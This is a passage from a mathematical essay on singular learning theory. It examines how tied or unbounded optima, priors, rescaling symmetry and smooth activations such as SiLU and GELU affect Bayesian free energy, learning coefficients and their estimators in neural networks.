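where I is the region that the sample favours. This is the usual theorem with w_I in place of w0. The square-root term is already inside the empirical loss, and one would count it twice by subtracting mu n^(1/2) as well. A criterion that starts from the fitted loss, as BIC does, includes it automatically.

The term still affects which model wins. For example, when the ReLU unit is fitted to |x| under uniform priors, a model that allows only w between 0 and 2 has the same lowest loss and the same lambda as one that allows w between -2 and 2. In half of all samples, w = 1 fits better, and the smaller model wins by about log 2 because its prior is twice as dense there. In the other half, w = -1 fits better, and the larger model wins by an average of 494 at a million data points. The larger model's mean advantage over all samples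 is therefore close to mu n^(1/2) = 247, but hardly any single comparison gives a value near that.

The first section's rule that the posterior favours the smaller learning coefficient between two regions of equal loss holds only if both regions give the same best distribution. If the distributions differ, sampling noise in the loss determines which region the posterior favours. Watanabe's formula for the local free energy leaves out this noise, so for a given sample, L_n(w_k) has to replace L(w_k) in the formula.

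Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior concentrates on the set of best parameters, and gave an example in which it never converges within that set. With two tied distributions, the log odds S follow a random walk without drift, which keeps changing sign. *Reproducible Model Selection* (2020) warns that the posterior probability of a model may swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

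Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculate how often the posterior strongly favors one of two equally wrong models. In their example, a fair coin is tossed and the models give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The posterior probability of the first model lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27 percent of data sets after 1,000 tosses, and in only 0.9 percent after a million. They suggest that comparisons between equally wrong models help to explain why Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees so often report near-certainty. Their classification is consistent with the role of essential uniqueness, because when two equally wrong models share the same best distribution, the posterior probability remains spread out across data sets instead of going to 0 or 1.

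### Infinitely many optima

If there are infinitely many optimal distributions, mu is the mean of the supremum of a Gaussian process. Nagayasu and Watanabe's proof covers only the finite case. For the general case, they point to the tube method, which approximates the distribution of such a supremum, and to chaining, which bounds its mean.

A full circle of optima shows what else can change. Let the truth be a standard normal distribution in the plane, and let the model be a normal distribution with the same covariance and mean (cos a, sin a), with a uniform prior on the angle a. Every a is optimal, so K is zero everywhere and the volume exponent is 0. Let R be the length of the vector sum of the data divided by n^(1/2), and theta its direction. The marginal likelihood then contains the average of exp(n^(1/2) R cos(a - theta)) over a, which is close to

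exp(n^(1/2) R) / (2 pi n^(1/2) R)^(1/2).

Since R has mean (pi/2)^(1/2), the mean free energy is

n L(w0) - 1.25 n^(1/2) + (1/4) log n + O(1).

The square-root term remains, but the coefficient of log n is 1/4 instead of 0. The posterior narrows to an arc of width about n^(-1/4). The volume function does not reflect this narrowing because K is zero all along the circle. Here averaging over the arc improves the prediction in essentially every sample, not just in rare ones.

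Nagayasu conjectures that no failure of the variance condition produces a term larger than n^(1/2). For the free energy, this follows if the central limit theorem holds uniformly over the parameter set. F_n is at least n times the smallest value of L_n, and under this condition that value is at most order n^(-1/2) below L(w0). The failure in the previous section produces a smaller term, of order n^(1/3).

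### Symmetry and near-ties

A tie arises naturally when some transformation of the data, such as a reflection, leaves the truth unchanged, the model contains the transformed version of each of its distributions, and no optimal distribution is itself symmetric. The last condition usually means that the model is too small. With a second unit, the ReLU model could represent |x| exactly, and its best distribution would be unique. Symmetries of the parameters, such as exchanging two hidden units, do not cause these ties because they leave the distribution unchanged.

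Whether the expansion applies depends on the sample as well as the true distribution. If someone adds the mirror image of every data point to the training set, the empirical losses at two mirror-image optima are exactly equal. But the data points are then no longer independent, so the expansion does not apply.

Without an exact symmetry, a small change in the truth will generally break the equality L(w1) = L(w2), so exact ties are unlikely for most real data. But a near-tie behaves like an exact one until n is large enough. If the second optimum's loss is higher by Delta, the difference contributes n Delta to the free energy and the noise contributes about n^(1/2) sigma, so the noise dominates until n is about (sigma/Delta)^2. Until then, the mean free energy still contains much of the square-root term. About a fifth of that term is left at n = (sigma/Delta)^2, and about 2 percent at four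 times that n.

In Yang and Zhu's second coin example, the models have heads probabilities 0.42 and 0.6, so the first is slightly less wrong. According to the formula, the crossover is at about 2,400 tosses. Yang and Zhu find that the worse model receives a posterior probability above 0.99 in more than 1 percent of data sets for every number of tosses n from 36 to 11,611. At n = 1,000, this happens in 14.8 percent of data sets.

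More candidates make such mistakes more likely. According to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), some bad distribution is substantially more likely to win by chance in a big misspecified model than in a correct one. Near-ties also weaken guarantees that hold for each truth separately. *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) notes that the constants in the best known fast-rate bounds tend to infinity as the truth approaches a tie. It also cites a result by Mendelson in which the truth moves towards a tie as n grows, and empirical loss minimisation converges only at a slow rate at every n.

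Suppose a slight asymmetry in the trapezoid model raises the mean squared error at one optimum by 1 percent, from 0.0837 to 0.0845. With sigma still near 4.44, Delta is about 0.01, and the crossover comes at roughly 180,000 data points. At the sample sizes Nagayasu and Watanabe simulated, the free energy would be almost the same as for an exact tie.

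## Optimal parameters that run off to infinity: rescaling symmetry and Gaussian priors

Watanabe's theorem assumes a compact (closed and bounded) parameter set. The weights of a ReLU network have no natural bound, and the optimal set W0 is usually unbounded too. ReLU units have a rescaling symmetry, which means that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. A curve of equally good parameters therefore runs off to infinity from any optimal parameter that uses a hidden unit.

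In that case the model still attains its lowest loss at finite parameters. In other models the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite parameter is optimal and W0 is empty. The tail of the prior then determines how the free energy grows.

### What a bounded parameter set provides

Compactness is used in both stages of the proof, and it also guarantees that an optimal parameter exists, because a continuous loss on a compact set attains its minimum. Troiani and Murfet use it for this last purpose. Watanabe adds that compactness keeps n L_n(w0) - n L_n(w^) of constant order, where w^ is the parameter that fits the sample best.

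This difference can grow in a ReLU network with unbounded weights. Let the true function be zero and x uniform on [0, 1], and let three units form a tent:

S max(0, x-b+t) - 2S max(0, x-b) + S max(0, x-b-t).

If the slope S can be of order n, the tent can be narrow enough to cover only one data point and match its noisy y exactly, which lowers n L_n by y^2/2. The largest of n standard normal errors is about (2 log n)^(1/2), so the gain is about log n. Bounding S reduces the gain to about (1/3) log n, which still grows with n because these units lack the analyticity that Watanabe's bound relies on.

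Such fits matter much less to a Bayesian learner, who averages over parameters instead of choosing the best one. Watanabe (2010) notes in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* that the maximum likelihood estimator often diverges in singular models, and prefers Bayesian estimation for this reason. His proofs still assume a compact parameter set.

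### An optimal set that is unbounded but attained

The product model has two parameters, a and b, and K = (ab - theta)^2, where theta is the true value of ab. A ReLU unit a max(0, bx) with positive b has the same loss up to a constant. We give a and b independent standard Gaussian priors.

If theta = 0, W0 consists of both axes, which are unbounded. The product ab has a known density, which is close to (1/pi) log(1/|z|) for small z. Integrating it over |z| < e^(1/2) gives, to leading order,

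V(e) ~ (1/pi) e^(1/2) log(1/e).

So lambda = 1/2 and m = 2, as for the uniform prior on a square in the first section. The logarithm comes from the origin, where the axes cross. Far out along an axis, the strip of good parameters narrows and the prior density falls off, so the distant parts of the axes affect only lower-order terms.

If theta = 1, W0 is the hyperbola b = 1/a. For a given a, b must lie within e^(1/2)/|a| of 1/a. Integrating the prior density over this strip gives

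V(e) ~ 0.27 e^(1/2),

so lambda = 1/2 and m = 1. The hyperbola is infinitely long, but the Gaussian prior gives it finite weight. Starting from a = b = 1 and rescaling by a factor of 3 already lowers the prior density 35-fold.

A flat prior on the box [-R, R]^2 has no such preference. The parameters with K below e then cover an area of about 8 e^(1/2) log R, so every tenfold increase in R adds the same amount. Dividing by the area of the box gives

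V(e) ~ 2 e^(1/2) (log R)/R^2.

For fixed R, the coefficient is still 1/2 with multiplicity 1. But if the box grows with the sample as R = n^k, the penalty becomes (1/2 + 2k) log n - log log n. This looks like the penalty of a model with multiplicity 2, although the hyperbola has no singular point.

Gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, does not drift along the hyperbola either. For each hidden ReLU unit, it conserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights, as Nurisso and colleagues show for general architectures. In the product model, this quantity is a^2 - b^2. A flow that starts at (2, 0.1) therefore ends near (2.06, 0.49), the only point on that branch of the hyperbola with the same value of a^2 - b^2.

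### When compactness can be relaxed

Restricting the integral to part of the parameter set, here a box, still gives an upper bound on the free energy, as in the bound for deep ReLU networks. The lower bound requires showing that distant parameters contribute little to the integral.

If the truth is realizable, a Gaussian prior is almost enough to achieve this. For each fixed w, exp(-n K_n(w)) is a likelihood ratio, and its mean over samples is at most 1. The expected contribution of all parameters beyond a radius R is therefore at most their prior probability, which is roughly exp(-R^2/2). With R^2 = 2(lambda + 1) log n, this is of order n^(-lambda-1), up to powers of log n, while the whole integral is of order n^(-lambda), so the parameters outside the ball of radius R are negligible. For lambda = 1/2 and a million data points, R is about 6.4. The ball still grows with n, so one must also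 check that the constants in the theorem grow no faster than a power of R. If so, the coefficient of log n is the same as on a compact set.

Published relaxations of the compactness assumption are more general but do not cover every case. According to *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), the theorem needs a compact parameter space only when the set of true parameters is not compact. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* similarly drops the assumption when W0 lies in a bounded neighbourhood, because contributions from distant parameters fall off exponentially.

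Both statements require K to stay bounded away from zero when |w| is large, or the prior to have a thin tail. Take a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w/(1 + w^2), and let the true mean be 0. The only optimal parameter is w = 0, but K also falls to zero like 1/(2w^2) as |w| grows. If the prior probability of |w| > R falls like R^(-1/2), the distant parameters contribute order e^(1/4) to V(e), which is more than the order e^(1/2) from parameters near zero. Lambda is therefore 1/4, whereas the parameters near zero alone would give 1/2.

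An active ReLU unit makes W0 unbounded anyway. For that case, *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* suggests adding a point at infinity, provided the log likelihood ratio extends analytically to it. Rescaling makes such an extension impossible. In the product model, each curve ab = t goes to infinity, and the distribution is the same everywhere on it. The log likelihood ratio therefore has a different limit for each t and doesn't even extend continuously. The same paper correctly notes that computers bound the weights in practice, but the bound is far too large to affect the free energy at realistic sample sizes. The paper's experiments use standard Gaussian priors.

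### A best fit at infinity

Logistic regression provides the simplest case in which the minimum is not attained. Let the input always be 1 and the label always be 1, and let the model give label 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(-w)). The loss has infimum 0, so K, now measured from the infimum, is

K = log(1 + exp(-w)).

K(w) is positive for every w and tends to zero as w grows. Every data point is the same, so K_n equals K and does not fluctuate randomly. The free energy is therefore exactly minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(-nK) against the prior.

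Substitute u = exp(-w). Infinity becomes the boundary point u = 0, where K = log(1 + u) is analytic and close to u. The loss therefore causes no difficulty, but the prior has changed. A two-sided exponential prior of rate r, with density (r/2) exp(-r|w|), turns into

(r/2) u^(r-1) for u between 0 and 1.

Integrating up to u = e gives V(e) ~ e^r/2, so lambda = r and m = 1. By choosing r, the statistician can make lambda any positive number, including an irrational number or a number above d/2 = 1/2. A Gaussian or Cauchy prior does not become a power of u, so the volume law fails.

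| Prior on w | V(e) for small e | Leading penalty | Penalty at a million data points | Generalization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cauchy | 1/(pi log(1/e)) | log log n | 3.8 | about 1/(n log n) |
| Two-sided exponential, rate r | e^r/2 | r log n | 14.5 for r = 1 | about r/n |
| Standard Gaussian | exp(-(log 1/e)^2/2) / ((2 pi)^(1/2) log(1/e)) | (1/2)(log n)^2 | 77 | about (log n)/n |

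K is below 1/n only when w exceeds about log n, so the penalty is roughly minus the log of the prior probability that w is that large. Under the Gaussian prior, V(e) shrinks faster than any power of e, so no finite learning coefficient exists. Under the Cauchy prior, V(e) shrinks more slowly than any power of e, so the exponent is 0, but the multiplicity would also have to be 0. V(e) still tends to 0 in this case, whereas for a dead unit it tends to a positive constant.

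The leading term for the Gaussian prior is a poor approximation at realistic sample sizes. It equals 95 at a million data points, while the actual penalty is about 77. Fitting a multiple of log n near this sample size would give a coefficient of about 11, and a larger one with more data.

Labels with a small error rate behave the same way when the sample is small enough. If the label is 0 with probability 1/1,000,000, the optimal w is finite, at about 13.8, and lambda = 1/2 once the sample is large enough. But a sample much smaller than a million will probably contain no 0, and its free energy follows the table.

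### How depth changes the prior's tail

The same Gaussian prior has a different effect if the network writes w as a product of weights. Replace w by ab in the logistic model. By rescaling, a and b can share the work equally, so an output of w requires weights of only w^(1/2) each. The prior density there is lower than at the origin by a factor of exp(-w) instead of exp(-w^2/2). Integrating the density of the product gives

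V(e) ~ e / (2 pi log(1/e))^(1/2),

and the penalty falls from (1/2)(log n)^2 to log n + (1/2) log log n.

With L weights in the product, the smallest half squared norm that gives output w is (L/2) w^(2/L), so the leading penalty is (L/2)(log n)^(2/L). For L ≥ 3, this grows more slowly than any positive multiple of log n.

The power 2/L also holds for ReLU classifiers. Suppose a network with L layers of weights and no biases can separate two noiseless classes with a positive margin. Multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L. A factor c of order (log n)^(1/L) therefore brings the cross-entropy loss below 1/n, and the margin stays positive under small changes in the weights' direction. Under a Gaussian prior, the penalty is at most a constant times (log n)^(2/L). The number of weights affects the constant but not the power. If inputs come arbitrarily close to the class boundary,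 there is no margin and the argument does not apply.

### Networks whose gradient flow must diverge

The minimum can also lie at infinity in regression. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, prove this for fully connected networks with activations such as tanh, softplus and GELU. SAD describes the activation, which is sublinear (it grows at most linearly), analytic, and definable in an o-minimal structure.

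Their argument has three parts.

1. If the target is a polynomial of degree at least 2, a network of this kind cannot equal it everywhere, because the network grows at most linearly along every ray. Analyticity and definability imply that a large enough finite data set already reveals the difference. The loss is therefore positive at every parameter.

2. A fixed network that is large enough can still approximate the polynomial arbitrarily well on any bounded set. The infimum of the loss is therefore zero.

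3. Gradient flow either converges to a critical point or diverges to infinity. In both cases, the loss tends to one of finitely many values. A flow that gets below all the positive ones must therefore approach loss zero, which it can do only at infinity.

The second part is easy to see for the target x^2, which needs only two hidden units. For an activation s with nonzero second derivative at c, the output

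(s(c + tx) + s(c - tx) - 2s(c)) / (t^2 s''(c))

tends to x^2 as t goes to 0. The outgoing weights are of order A = 1/t^2 and the error is of order t^2, so K is of order 1/A^2. Under a Gaussian prior, this route costs order A^2 in prior density and n/A^2 in fit. Balancing the two shows that the penalty is at most of order n^(1/2). Unless some other route approaches the target much faster, the penalty grows like a power of n, and again no learning coefficient exists.

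The theorem concerns gradient flow, not stochastic gradient descent, and its last part assumes a sufficiently good starting point. In experiments with polynomial targets, Kranz and colleagues train networks with three hidden layers from twenty random starting points for each of five activations. The norm of the parameters grows as the loss falls, even though the starting points are not specially chosen. They find the same growth when networks learn solutions of two differential equations and when they classify handwritten digits. The digit experiment is weaker evidence for their mechanism, because cross-entropy on separable classes makes the weights grow anyway, as in the logistic example.

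Kranz and colleagues note that adding an L2 penalty to the loss restores a global minimum. This penalty is the negative log of a Gaussian prior, up to a constant. In the logistic model with a standard Gaussian prior, the penalised optimum is w = 11.4 at n = 10^6 data points and keeps growing roughly like log n. With the penalty, each sample has a finite best parameter, but the volume law still fails.

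### ReLU networks and jumps

Kranz and colleagues point out that their divergence result does not hold for ReLU, because ReLU networks do have a best fit to a polynomial target. A target with a jump is different. Let x be uniform on [-1, 1], let the true function be 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, and let two ReLU units form a ramp of slope A:

A max(0, x + 1/(2A)) - A max(0, x - 1/(2A)).

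The ramp differs from the jump only on an interval of length 1/A, and for A above 1/2 the loss is K = 1/(48A). The infimum is zero, but no finite A attains it.

If A has a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty is close to the smallest value of n/(48A) + A^2/2, which is (3/2)(n/48)^(2/3), or about 1,140 at a million data points. If A has a Cauchy prior, the probability that A exceeds 1/(48e) is about 48e/pi, so the volume law holds with lambda = 1 and the penalty is log n. Unlike in the logistic model, the Cauchy prior gives a positive coefficient here, because the loss falls like a power of the weight instead of exponentially.

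Rescaling also reduces the Gaussian penalty here. If each unit has separate incoming and outgoing weights, the two weights can share the slope, and a slope of A adds about A per unit to the penalty. Minimising n/(48A) + 2A over A gives a total penalty of about 0.4 n^(1/2), or 410 at a million data points.

### Rescaling and sampling around one point

When the minimum is attained, rescaling does not change the local learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues prove this for every smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Near the parameter, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so the exponent and multiplicity stay the same. The volume at a fixed tolerance and Hessian-based measures of flatness do change.

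The practical estimator lacks this invariance. It samples from a posterior at inverse temperature 1/log n, multiplied by exp(-gamma |w - w*|^2/2), a Gaussian factor that keeps the sampler near the trained parameter w*. This factor depends on the distance between w and w*, which rescaling changes.

A single unit with 101 incoming weights shows the effect. Suppose that it is active on all the data, so that the output is a(w·x), where x has uncorrelated components of variance 1. Let the true function be v·x with |v| = 1. Then K = |aw - v|^2/2 and lambda = 50.5 at every optimal parameter. At the rescaled parameter a = 1/c, w = cv, turning w by a given distance changes the function only 1/c times as much as before. In a quadratic approximation, the estimator returns

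1/2 + 50 / (1 + gamma c^2 (log n)/n).

With gamma = 1 and a million data points, this is 50.5 at c = 1, but 25.5 at c = 269 and 0.54 at c = 10,000. At c = 10,000, the Gaussian factor rather than the loss confines the sampler in 100 directions. A stronger Gaussian factor makes the estimate more sensitive to c. With gamma = 100 and n = 60,000, the values Lau and colleagues use for a digit classifier, the unit would lose half of the 50 at c = 7.4. They warn that a large gamma can overwhelm the signal from the loss, and recommend values between 1 and 10 when the sampler works poorly.

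A small fixed gamma has the opposite drawback. The Gaussian factor is positive everywhere, so with enough data even distant optimal parameters affect the sampling. For K = a^2 b^4, the local coefficient at (0, 3) is 1/2, but the line b = 0 has coefficient 1/4 and dominates as n grows. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the coefficient in the localized free energy equals the local one under suitable conditions on gamma, but they don't specify those conditions. The two examples suggest letting gamma grow faster than log n but more slowly than any power of n.

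They also test rescaling directly. They take a small ReLU network, rescale two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and estimate the coefficient each time. The estimates stay the same up to statistical error. To achieve this, they use the loss on the full data set and a preconditioner, which gives each layer its own step size. Without one, rescaling by c changes the ratio of curvatures between the two layers by c^4, and the sampler needs impractically small steps. (As printed, the update scales the gradient but not the noise, and its factors are the reciprocals of those that would undo the rescaling. Both are presumably slips.)

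Lau and colleagues set the preconditioner by hand from the known factor, and say a practical method would have to learn it. A correct preconditioner only speeds up the sampler and leaves its target distribution, including the Gaussian factor, unchanged. By the formula above, estimates can stay constant over such a range only if gamma is much smaller than the curvature of the loss, or if the Gaussian factor is rescaled along with the weights. The experiment therefore shows that invariant estimates are possible for a known rescaling, but not that the standard sampler produces them on a trained network whose layers have very different scales.

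## Replacing ReLU by softplus, GELU or SiLU

The obvious way to restore analyticity is to replace ReLU by a smooth function of nearly the same shape. Three such functions are common. Each can have a sharpness parameter tau > 0:

- softplus, (1/tau) log(1 + exp(tau t))
- SiLU, or swish, t / (1 + exp(-tau t))
- GELU, t Phi(tau t), where Phi is the distribution function of a standard normal variable.

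The usual versions have tau = 1, although *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (2020) notes that some networks learn the sharpness of SiLU as a weight. All three functions approach ReLU as tau grows. Softplus lies above ReLU by at most 0.69/tau, while SiLU and GELU lie below it by at most 0.28/tau and 0.17/tau.

Softplus, GELU and SiLU are all real analytic. The argument of the logarithm in softplus and the denominator in SiLU are always at least 1, and the normal distribution function Phi in GELU equals its Taylor series everywhere. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so networks built from these activations are too. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) relies on the same fact and also treats attention layers as analytic. If the inputs and weights are bounded and the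 model contains the true distribution, Watanabe's theorem applies in full to such a network.

The replacement also works well in practice. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Swish*, found that SiLU tends to do better than ReLU in deeper models. Murfet and colleagues infer that the non-analyticity of ReLU is probably not fundamental. But accuracy after training is weak evidence about learning coefficients, and a smooth network's coefficient can differ from the ReLU network's no matter how sharp the activation is.

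### Two limits that do not commute

For the earlier unit with a free slope, let x be uniform on [0, 1], w be uniform on [-1, 1] and the true function be zero. With ReLU, half of the prior mass lies on optimal parameters, so lambda is 0. If the output is instead SiLU(wx) with sharpness tau, K is close to w^2/24 for small w, because SiLU(t) is close to t/2 near zero. The only optimal parameter is w = 0, so lambda = 1/2 for every finite tau.

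For negative w, the output is at most 0.28/tau in absolute value, so K is at most about 0.039/tau^2. When n is far below 26 tau^2, nK is close to zero on the whole negative half, so the smooth model behaves like the ReLU model. Once |w| is well above 1/tau, K is even smaller, close to 0.079/(tau^3 |w|), because the output differs from zero only for small x. Most of the negative half therefore still counts as optimal until n is of order 13 tau^3.

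For tau = 100, the penalty is as follows.

| Data points | ReLU | SiLU, tau = 100 | Asymptotic formula for SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.69 | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| 10 million | 0.69 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 100 million | 0.69 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The penalty tends to that of ReLU as tau grows with n fixed, and eventually follows (1/2) log n as n grows with tau fixed. Between these two regimes, it can grow much faster than either formula predicts. From 10 million to 100 million data points it rises by 5.4, an apparent coefficient of 2.4 on log n in a model with one parameter.

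The result also depends on the choice of smooth function. GELU gives lambda = 1/2, like SiLU. Softplus never outputs zero, and its loss is lowest at the end of the interval, w = -1. K rises linearly from there, which gives lambda = 1. These three coefficients are the same for every tau, so none of them tends to the ReLU value of 0.

For softplus, GELU and SiLU, the version with sharpness tau, evaluated at t, equals 1/tau times the standard version evaluated at tau t. If all weights and biases are free, changing tau therefore only rescales some of the parameters, so sharpening the activation leaves local learning coefficients unchanged. For the same reason, a standard SiLU unit with large incoming weights acts like a sharp one, so tau alone does not determine how close a network is to ReLU.

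Smoothing changes lambda even for an ordinary active unit. The ReLU unit a max(0, wx + b) has lambda = 1 because of its rescaling symmetry. A SiLU unit lacks this symmetry. Its three parameters affect the output independently, and lambda is 3/2 when the truth is such a unit. But K remains very flat along the former symmetry direction. With x uniform on [0, 1] and true values a = w = 1, multiplying w and b by exp(h) and dividing a by the same factor gives K close to h^2/(2 tau^3) for small h. At tau = 100, detecting this change takes about two million data points.

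Smoothing can lower lambda as well. In the earlier model of two units with a shared hinge, K grows like |t|^3, where t is the gap between the hinges. With a smooth activation, K grows like t^4 once the gap is much smaller than 1/tau, so the local coefficient falls from 4/3 to 5/4.

If the data come from the ReLU unit max(0, x - b0), a single SiLU unit can match it only as the incoming weight c tends to infinity, so no finite parameter is optimal. At incoming weight c, K is of order 1/c^3. Balancing n/c^3 against the c^2 term from a Gaussian prior gives a penalty of order n^(2/5), so there is no learning coefficient, although the ReLU model has lambda = 1 for the same truth.

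### The 2020 comparison of ReLU and SiLU

Murfet and colleagues estimated coefficients for both activations. Their model has two inputs drawn uniformly from the square [-1, 1]^2, five hidden units and an output bias, which makes 21 parameters. The true network has m = 3, 4 or 5 active units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions. Each active unit has bias -1/3 and outgoing weight 1. The prior is normal with standard deviation 50, each data set has 1,000 points, and the SiLU networks use tau = 100.

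The estimates use tempered posteriors, in which the likelihood is raised to a power beta. If Watanabe's conditions hold, the posterior mean of n L_n(w) is nearly linear in 1/beta, with slope lambda. For each data set, 20,000 samples were drawn at each of five values of beta around 1/log(20,000), or 0.10, and a line was fitted to the resulting means. The estimate of lambda is the average slope over data sets. Standard deviations are in brackets.

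| True units m | ReLU estimate | SiLU estimate | R^2, ReLU and SiLU | (3m+1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 (0.027) | 0.522 (0.026) | 0.984, 0.979 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.540 (0.025) | 0.539 (0.021) | 0.991, 0.988 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.555 (0.002) | 0.556 (0.021) | 0.993, 0.991 | 8 |

The two activations agree closely, and the lines fit well. The increase with m, which the paper reports as confirming its prediction, is only about one standard deviation. (The standard deviation of 0.002 is a tenth of the others and may be a misprint.)

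The values in the last column appear too low. For m = 5, the optimal set has five dimensions, one for each unit's rescaling. If K is quadratic in the other 16 directions, lambda is 8, more than ten times the estimate. Aoyagi's formula for ReLU networks also gives 8, with 3/2 for each unit and 1/2 for the output bias. The formula applies because the hinges in this network are separate and cross the square. Murfet and colleagues conclude instead that K does not behave like a quadratic form. For the smaller truths, the same count gives 5 and 6.5, because the surplus units can be inactive.

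The estimates are probably low because the tempered posterior has little mass near the true network. Suppose that all five units are dead and the output bias alone fits the data. For m = 5, the best constant has K of about 0.07, so n beta K contributes about 7 to the free energy. Under this prior a unit is dead on the whole square with probability 0.11, so five dead units add about 11, and the bias adds about 6, for a total of 24. The region around the true network has no misfit, but 16 combinations of parameters must be close to their true values under a very wide prior, which adds roughly 50 to 60. Nearly all of the tempered posterior should therefore consist of almost constant functions. In that region only the output bias matters and the slope is 1/2, just below all six estimates.

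This would also explain why the two activations agree, since a nearly dead SiLU unit with tau = 100 outputs almost nothing. The exact coefficients differ, however. With m = 5, the SiLU network has no rescaling symmetry, all 21 parameters matter near the true network, and the local coefficient is 10.5 instead of 8.

An estimate at a single n measures how the volume V(e) changes near e = 1/(n beta), which is about 0.01 here. The estimates for the two activations can agree at that tolerance whatever their limits as e goes to 0, and a good straight-line fit over a narrow range of beta doesn't determine those limits either. Separating the two activations would require n beta well above tau^3, which is a million here. A smaller tau would make the experiment feasible, but the smooth network would then be a poorer substitute for ReLU.

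### Taylor coefficients and upper bounds

For an analytic activation, the learning coefficient depends on which terms of the Taylor series at zero are present. Consider H hidden units with one input, one output and no biases, and a true function of zero. Expanding the activation in powers of its argument turns the output into

c_1 (sum of a_i b_i) x + c_2 (sum of a_i b_i^2) x^2 + c_3 (sum of a_i b_i^3) x^3 + ...,

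where the b_i are incoming and the a_i outgoing weights. K is small only if the sum is small at every order k whose coefficient c_k is nonzero. The identity activation imposes one condition. Tanh, which has only odd powers, imposes one at each odd order.

Small incoming weights b_i make these conditions easier to meet. If every b_i has size r, the order-k sum has size about r^k, so the high-order conditions hold automatically. At low orders the outgoing weights a_i still have to cancel. Making r smaller relaxes the conditions on the a_i but multiplies the volume by r^H. Choosing r to best balance these two effects gives an upper bound on lambda.

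Kurumadani derives such a bound for networks with N inputs, M outputs and H hidden units, when the truth has H* units, and explains it as a shopping problem. The budget is N(H - H*), the number of incoming weights of surplus units. For each order k with a nonzero coefficient, the shop stocks items at price k, one for each output and each monomial of degree k in the inputs. The buyer takes the cheapest items first, may buy a fraction of the last one, and wants at most M(H - H*) items in total. Then

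lambda ≤ (M + N) H*/2 + (number of items bought)/2.

With one input, one output, 128 hidden units and a true function of zero, the total to allocate is 128. For tanh, the successive amounts are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first eleven add up to 121, and the remaining 7 covers 7/23 of the twelfth.

| Activation | Orders present | Items bought | Bound on lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
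| Tanh | 1, 3, 5, 7, ... | 11.30 | 5.65 |
| SiLU and GELU | 1, 2, 4, 6, ... | 11.77 | 5.89 |
| exp(t) - 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 15.50 | 7.75 |

A regular model with these 256 parameters would have lambda = 128. SiLU and GELU have the same upper bound because each is t/2 plus an even function. Kurumadani proves only this bound for them, but the values for the identity, tanh and exp(t) - 1 are exact, since they match coefficients from earlier work.

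When the truth has active units, surplus units can also copy one of them instead of shrinking to zero. The expansion is then around the copied unit's incoming weight, where even tanh generally has terms of every order. But a first-order change in a copy has the same effect as a change in the original, so with one output there is no separate first-order term. With one input and one output, copying gives a smaller bound than shrinking to zero for SiLU with fewer than 17 surplus units, and the two bounds are equal at 17. For tanh they are equal at 9.

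The bound can be loose. For the identity activation with d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a true function that is identically zero, it gives d^2/2, while the exact coefficient is about 3d^2/8. The proof also assumes that the activation vanishes at zero, which excludes softplus, and that the monomials in the inputs are linearly independent. The second assumption rules out treating hidden biases as weights on a constant input, so the theorem does not directly cover networks with hidden biases, which people usually train.

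Watanabe's bound for tanh networks that learn zero comes from the same compromise, with incoming weights of size n^(-t) and t chosen optimally. We can therefore use the shopping rule to check the earlier figure of 13,737 for 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. The budget is one million. There are 10,000 items at price 1, and the remaining 990,000 buys 330,000 items at price 3. The bound is half the total of 340,000 items, or 170,000. The proof does not support 13,737 at this width, because that figure comes from a limiting formula that holds only for far wider networks. The bound of 170,000 is still well below the 500,000 that Watanabe obtains when the incoming weights are random and fixed.

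### How much data the limit needs

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that the asymptotic coefficient can be irrelevant at any realistic sample size. His example is the tanh network with 128 hidden units, one standard normal input and a true function equal to zero. He writes the output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution. K is then half the sum of their squared coefficients, so each polynomial, or mode, contributes separately.

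The coefficients of high modes are tiny, and their rate of decay depends on the distance from the real line to the nearest complex singularity of tanh, which is pi/2. The squared coefficient of mode k is of order exp(-pi k^(1/2)), so the mode is undetectable until the number of data points n is about exp(pi k^(1/2)). Each detectable mode adds at most 1/2 to an estimate of the learning coefficient. Vaintrob took the asymptotic coefficient to be 64, which would require 128 detectable modes. Only odd modes count because tanh is odd, so by this count detecting 128 of them would take about 10^22 data points.

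The value 64 is wrong. Watanabe's formula gives 64 if the incoming weights are fixed, but the exact coefficient with all weights free is 5.65. Readers pointed out the error, as did Watanabe by email. Vaintrob accepted the correction but replied that it does not change the fundamental issue.

The correction weakens the argument for normal inputs. About 12 odd modes are now enough, the last of degree 23, and by the same count that last mode becomes detectable at a few million data points. This is a lower limit on the necessary sample size, because the 128 units may not be able to vary all these modes independently.

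For bounded inputs, the delay is much longer. If the inputs lie in [-1, 1] and the incoming weights are at most 1, a polynomial of degree 5 approximates each hidden unit to within 0.0004. If the outgoing weights are of order 1 with random signs, the remainder contributes less than a millionth to K. At a million data points, only the parts of degree 1, 3 and 5 are detectable, so the estimate is at most about 1.5. Getting close to 5.65 would take more than 10^20 data points. Vaintrob's main point therefore still holds here, despite the smaller coefficient.

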